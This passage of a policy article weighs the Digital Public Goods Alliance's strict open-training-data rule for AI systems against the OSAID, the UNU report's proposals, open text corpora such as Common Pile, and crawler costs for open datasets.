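These conditions target restrictive licences, not missing data, although the Act as adopted in 2024 requires even exempt developers to publish a summary of their training data. The exemptions mainly benefit makers of smaller models and matter less to the largest companies than discussions of open-washing suggest. Models that the EU classes as posing systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable ones, do not qualify under any licence. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists extra duties for their developers, including notifying the Commission and taking steps on safety and security.

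### Which test is the better guard

A buyer would get the same result from either test for the releases that attract most of the criticism. Llama and any other model with a restrictive licence fail both, as does a model like Mistral 3, which has a good licence but no proper account of its data. The malaria classifier trained on open images, by contrast, passes both.

The tests give different results for developers who describe their data fully but do not release it. Most of these developers are not open-washing in any ordinary sense, because they say what they have withheld. The alliance's rule does help protect against developers whose descriptions are wrong or flattering, but a reviewer who receives a dataset cannot easily tell whether the developer also trained on other data.

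The alliance's test therefore guards against open-washing better than the OSAID does, but mainly because someone checks each application. If an independent body reviewed developers' data descriptions in the same way, the OSAID would catch most open-washing without excluding models trained on patient records. The alliance's review protects only people who consult its registry, and a company that never applies can still call its model open.

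## What the strict rule has achieved and what it costs

In early July 2026, the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPG Registry* had 243 entries, three of which were AI systems. By then the alliance had been taking AI submissions under its updated standard for more than a year.

Two UN statements from June differ on how many AI systems had been recognized under the standard. Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University (UNU), wrote that "not a single AI system" had been recognized, in his foreword to the *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods Report* (2026) from UNU and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (UN ODET). The report's press release said "few" had. The foreword was probably out of date. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *2025 DPG Ecosystem Report*, published in early 2026, said the Secretariat had not yet found an AI system that met its criteria. If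 that was correct, all three listings date from roughly the first half of 2026. It is unclear whether any of the goods added since July are AI systems.

The training-data rule may not be the only reason the number is so small. In the UNU report, Stinckwich and colleagues suspect that the rule doesn't fit how most public-interest AI is built, but they also note that the few applications under review in late 2025 raised unresolved questions about preventing harm as well as about data. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *About Digital Public Goods* gives a total of 265 applications for 2026, with no separate figure for AI. Even a full list of rejections would understate the rule's effect, because developers who know their data is closed have little reason to apply.

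AI also enters the registry by other routes. In October, the Digital Public Goods Alliance (2026) described how the Community Health Toolkit, listed software for frontline health workers, is adding AI features while staying within the standard. The same month, the alliance launched a collection of digital public goods for AI developers, whose first entries included language datasets, safety tools and a platform for comparing models. These help people who build AI, but the registry still has very few finished AI systems for a ministry to choose from.

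The rule has one clear benefit for that ministry, which does not have to ask whether a listed AI system's data is open. The alliance has also tried to increase the supply of open data. Ayodeji (2025) describes a toolkit for collecting and preparing datasets, and conversations with more than ten teams that had made them. One team working with fishing communities lost sensors to the heat and struggled with the range of local dialects. Other teams waited a long time because existing datasets had no clear licence, or found that governments had locked the data they needed. The alliance has yet to point to a developer who opened a dataset because of the rule, which would be a stronger achievement.

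### The UN University study

The Asian Development Bank commissioned the UNU report. The bank joined the alliance in 2024 and intends to submit its own digital products for listing, so it has a stake in how strict the standard is. Two of its directors warn in their foreword to the report that requiring full openness could create risks of misuse.

The researchers asked 20 experts whether AI systems need their own definition as digital public goods. Nine said yes, four said no, and seven wanted to add AI criteria to the existing definition. Technical developers tended to favour a separate definition because AI differs so much from ordinary software. Opponents feared it would fragment regulation and distract from whether a tool improves people's lives.

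In a separate survey, 37 people rated the attributes of an AI digital public good from 1 to 5. "Freely accessible", meaning without interference from a third party, scored highest, with an average of 4.70. "Free of charge" scored lowest, at 4.03, although respondents from countries less prepared for AI rated it significantly higher than other respondents did.

Respondents who gave "open-source" a higher rating tended to give lower ratings to the attributes concerned with public benefit and the SDGs. These ratings measure what respondents thought important, so the negative correlation is no evidence that open source systems do less good. Stinckwich and colleagues read too much into it when they take it as a sign that pushing for maximum openness can conflict with safe and beneficial outcomes.

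It could also be chance. With 37 respondents, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.33 in either direction to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Ten attributes would produce 45 pairs, and about two of those would pass by chance.

The interviews are also a weak measure of opinion. If one person had moved from the first group to the third, the two groups would have been the same size. The researchers also chose their interviewees for their expertise, so the answers cannot show what governments or users in general want. The interviews are more useful as a source of arguments.

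### A pass mark or a scale

The interviewees described three groups of barriers to openness. Before release, developers may hold personal or copyrighted data that they cannot publish, or may not know where their data came from. After release, anyone can remove a model's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks or misinformation, and officials may misuse it because nobody has trained them. The third group is legal and concerns how far anyone can enforce a licence for weights.

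Only the first group is relevant to whether training data should be open, and only part of it supports a looser rule. A developer that cannot trace its data will struggle to write the description the OSAID requires, so it would have trouble with either test. Keeping the data closed would do little to reduce the dangers after release, because they come mostly from publishing the weights, which both tests require.

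Stinckwich and colleagues recommend two changes to how the alliance treats openness. The first is to use the Model Openness Framework to describe how much of a system its developers have released, without setting a pass mark. The second is to create a "data stewardship pathway" that would let developers offer governed access to sensitive data instead of publishing it. This second recommendation is in tension with the survey, because governed access requires a third party's permission, and the attribute respondents valued most included freedom from third parties.

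The alliance replied on 23 June 2026. Gimpel and Mirón Torres write that the alliance also uses the framework, to organise its requirements for data, code and models, but that an AI system either is a digital public good or is not. Instead of making exceptions now, they would rather build tools for governing data first and then let the standard "evolve responsibly".

This order has some merit, because the value of governed access depends on the body that grants it. If the alliance accepted such arrangements before deciding who may apply, what they may be charged and how quickly they must get an answer, a developer could satisfy the rule by offering an application form and never processing the applications.

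The open tools for preparing data are also inadequate in practice. The medical data teams Ayodeji spoke to had built their own processing systems and labelled the data on proprietary platforms. Most of the open alternatives needed local installation and could not support many experts working remotely.

Gimpel and Mirón Torres weaken the reply by not specifying which tools would be enough, who should build them or by when. The alliance has a "maturity framework", which product owners use to assess how well they run their projects, but it does not cover gated data. Nordhaug had asked for time on much the same grounds in 2024. A developer with sensitive data cannot tell when, or whether, to expect an exception.

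### A model trained on hospital records

Suppose a group of hospitals trains a model on patient records to predict which newborns will need intensive care. The hospitals publish the code and weights, and let approved researchers examine the records on a secure computer. The alliance would reject this model. Under the UNU proposals it might qualify, with a note of which components are open.

A health ministry in another country would want to run the model, check that it works for local babies, and update it as treatment changes. It could run the model and test it on its own patients without the original records. If the model did badly, an approved engineer could use governed access to those records to find out why. For example, the original hospitals might have recorded birth weight differently, or their data might include few premature babies.

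The alliance's case is strongest on updating the model. The ministry could fine-tune it on local records, but would need the hospitals' permission each time it retrained the model from scratch on the original data. The hospitals might start charging, tighten their conditions or shut down the secure computer when a grant runs out, so a ministry that chose the model for independence would still depend on a supplier.

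Still, the ministry would probably prefer this model to none. The hospitals also get no credit under the alliance's rule for the access they provide, since the alliance would reject the model even if they provided none. A separate listing, clearly marked as having gated data, would reward the hospitals without presenting the model as fully open. The old worry that tiers for AI would spread to software looks manageable, because the registry already has separate categories for AI and software, and software rarely depends on private records.

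The harm from leaving such models out depends on how much a listing helps, which is hard to measure. In November 2026, the Digital Public Goods Alliance published a study of 18 listed software products and found 244 deployments in 103 countries, about three-quarters of them in low- and lower-middle-income countries. The study suggests that the countries most likely to use a listed health model are the ones with the least money to build their own, although it does not show that governments chose the software because it was listed.

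### Whether large models can comply

Copyright is a much bigger problem than privacy for general-purpose language models, because these models need huge amounts of text and most text on the web has no open licence.

The Common Pile, which EleutherAI and its partners released in June 2025, is the best evidence that a language model can be trained on open data alone. It contains eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, books, code and transcripts. The team accepted only works in the public domain or under licences that meet the Open Definition, the standard the alliance uses for data. The team also tried to screen out "licence laundering", where someone posts another person's work under a licence they had no right to grant. Checking the rights in the text itself avoids the problem that makes OLMo's status uncertain.

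The team then used the collection to train two language models, called Comma, with seven billion weights each. The first was trained on one trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the second on two trillion. They performed about as well as the Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing.

A Comma model could therefore probably meet the alliance's data rule if its test sets also had open licences. Its developers would still need to show how it served one of the SDGs. But Llama 1 and Llama 2 date from 2023, and the leading open-weight models of late 2026 are far more capable. Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth* reports that an OECD paper for the G7 put the performance of open models at about 90% of that of closed ones. That figure is for open-weight models, most of which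 would fail the alliance's test.

More open text is becoming available. The French company Pleias has built Common Corpus, a dataset of two trillion tokens, while developers of leading models train on tens of trillions. Its makers call it "one very modest attempt" in OpenUK's *The Commons we have not yet created* (2026). In July 2026 Open Future published a study arguing that European libraries could build a shared dataset of public-domain books in many languages. This would help with languages that have little text online, although books old enough to be out of copyright contain little modern medicine.

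The alliance seems content to leave the largest models aside. In *Reflections from AI Impact Summit 2026*, Gimpel and Taneja (2026) suggest that publishing all the training data may be easier for smaller models built for one task. This is true of a crop-disease classifier trained from scratch, but less so of a chatbot that advises farmers, because the cheapest way for a small team to make one is to fine-tune somebody else's language model. The chatbot would presumably fail the alliance's standard because of the base model's data, even if the team published all of its own. Models like Comma matter for this reason. A weak base model with open data may be more useful to such a team than a strong one that rules out a listing, if the team cares about being listed.

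### Who else uses the data

Some supporters of open data worry that companies will take it and give nothing back. Since an open licence cannot exclude commercial users, a company may train a closed model on a community's recordings and sell the result, even to that community.

Tech Policy Press' *What the India AI Summit Leaders Declaration Means* complains that volunteers do the work of producing open software and data, which large AI companies then use at no cost. At the summit, Yasha Khandelwal, founder of the Indian start-up Tech4Biz, said that open source was lowering barriers for local developers but that large companies still benefited disproportionately because they had more resources. Pleias draws a similar conclusion from Common Corpus, arguing that without public computing power, open data ends up feeding closed systems.

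There is also a more immediate cost. Automated programs that collect text for AI companies can overload a website, and the project behind it has to pay for the extra traffic. Gimpel (2026), in *Navigating the Paradox of Open*, introduces two guides for the owners of open datasets and content. One is a set of recommendations from projects including Wikipedia and Open Food Facts. The other sorts possible defences into six layers:

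| Layer | Examples |
|---|---|
| Law and institutions | Taxes on data use, licences that pass obligations on to models |
| Legal and economic barriers | Paywalls, paid access for companies |
| Published preferences | Machine-readable notices asking crawlers to stay away |
| Network controls | Limits on how fast a visitor can download |
| Checks on visitors | Puzzles to tell people from programs |
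| Changes to the data | Isolating the data or deliberately corrupting it |

Some of these defences fit an open standard better than others. Limiting download speed leaves everyone free to use the data, but putting the only copy behind a paywall does not, and corrupting the data makes it useless to honest researchers. This is why the second guide compares the defences with the Open Definition. Gimpel treats technical measures as a first line of defence and expects lasting solutions to come from law and policy.

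The strict rule probably adds little to the traffic problem, because crawlers mostly strain live websites and a developer can put a finished training set on a file-hosting service. The rule does add to the unfairness. A small public-interest team has to give its data to everyone to get a listing, while a company that uses the data owes the team only what the licence requires, often just a credit. Governed access would let a community set terms, such as a share of the income or a free copy of the model, so there is a fairness argument as well as a privacy argument for the UNU's stewardship pathway. But a dataset with such terms would no longer be open, and small developers elsewhere would also have to negotiate for it.

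### The review of the data clause

The alliance promised to review its AI rules after one year. In June 2026 Gimpel and Mirón Torres confirmed that the review would consider how the open-data clause applies to AI systems. They also welcomed the UNU report as a contribution. The alliance had not announced a result by 18 November.

The alliance could compromise by adopting the G7's exception for data that is legally or technically impossible to share. The newborn model could then qualify wherever privacy law forbids the hospitals to share their records. The alliance could also require governed access in such cases, which the G7 does not. Gimpel and Mirón Torres mention the G7 text mainly as a sign that there is still no global agreement on what openness in AI means.

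The alliance's members met in Paris in mid-November. The Open Knowledge Foundation's preview, *Attribution, Commons and Open Source AI* (2026), lists a session on putting the OSAID into practice, with the OSI, Creative Commons and the alliance's standards team. The agenda covered licensing, privacy and verification, and whether it helps to distinguish open weights from open source AI. Another session was to discuss using the DPG Standard to make AI systems credit their sources, which would address part of the complaint about companies that give nothing back. The organisers have not published conclusions from either session.

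Two commitments that new members made at the meeting may produce better evidence than the survey did. Kazakhstan will use its national projects to test ways of developing and sharing AI-based digital public goods, working with the Asian Development Bank and the UNU. The Inria Foundation, part of France's national computing research institute, plans to nominate Pl@ntNet, which identifies plants from photographs. If the foundation submits it as an AI system, reviewers will have to decide whether an established service built on pictures from many contributors can meet the data rule.
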